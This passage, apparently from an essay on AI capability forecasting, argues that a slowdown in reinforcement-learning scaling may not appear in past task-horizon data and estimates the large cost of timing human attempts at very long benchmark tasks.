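A slowdown in RL may not be visible in past task horizons either. If developers could multiply RL compute cheaply until mid-2026, every earlier data point comes from that period, and fitting those points more precisely would not show what happens after it ends. Evidence about RL budgets or the returns to RL could reveal a coming slowdown before the trend line does.

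Longer tasks would make a break easier to detect, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. At that hourly cost, the same number of attempts at 950-hour tasks, the length in the slowest projection, would take 95,000 hours and cost about $30 million. Attempts at tasks as long as those in the fastest projection would cost more than $850 million, and one person would need 14 years to finish a single attempt.
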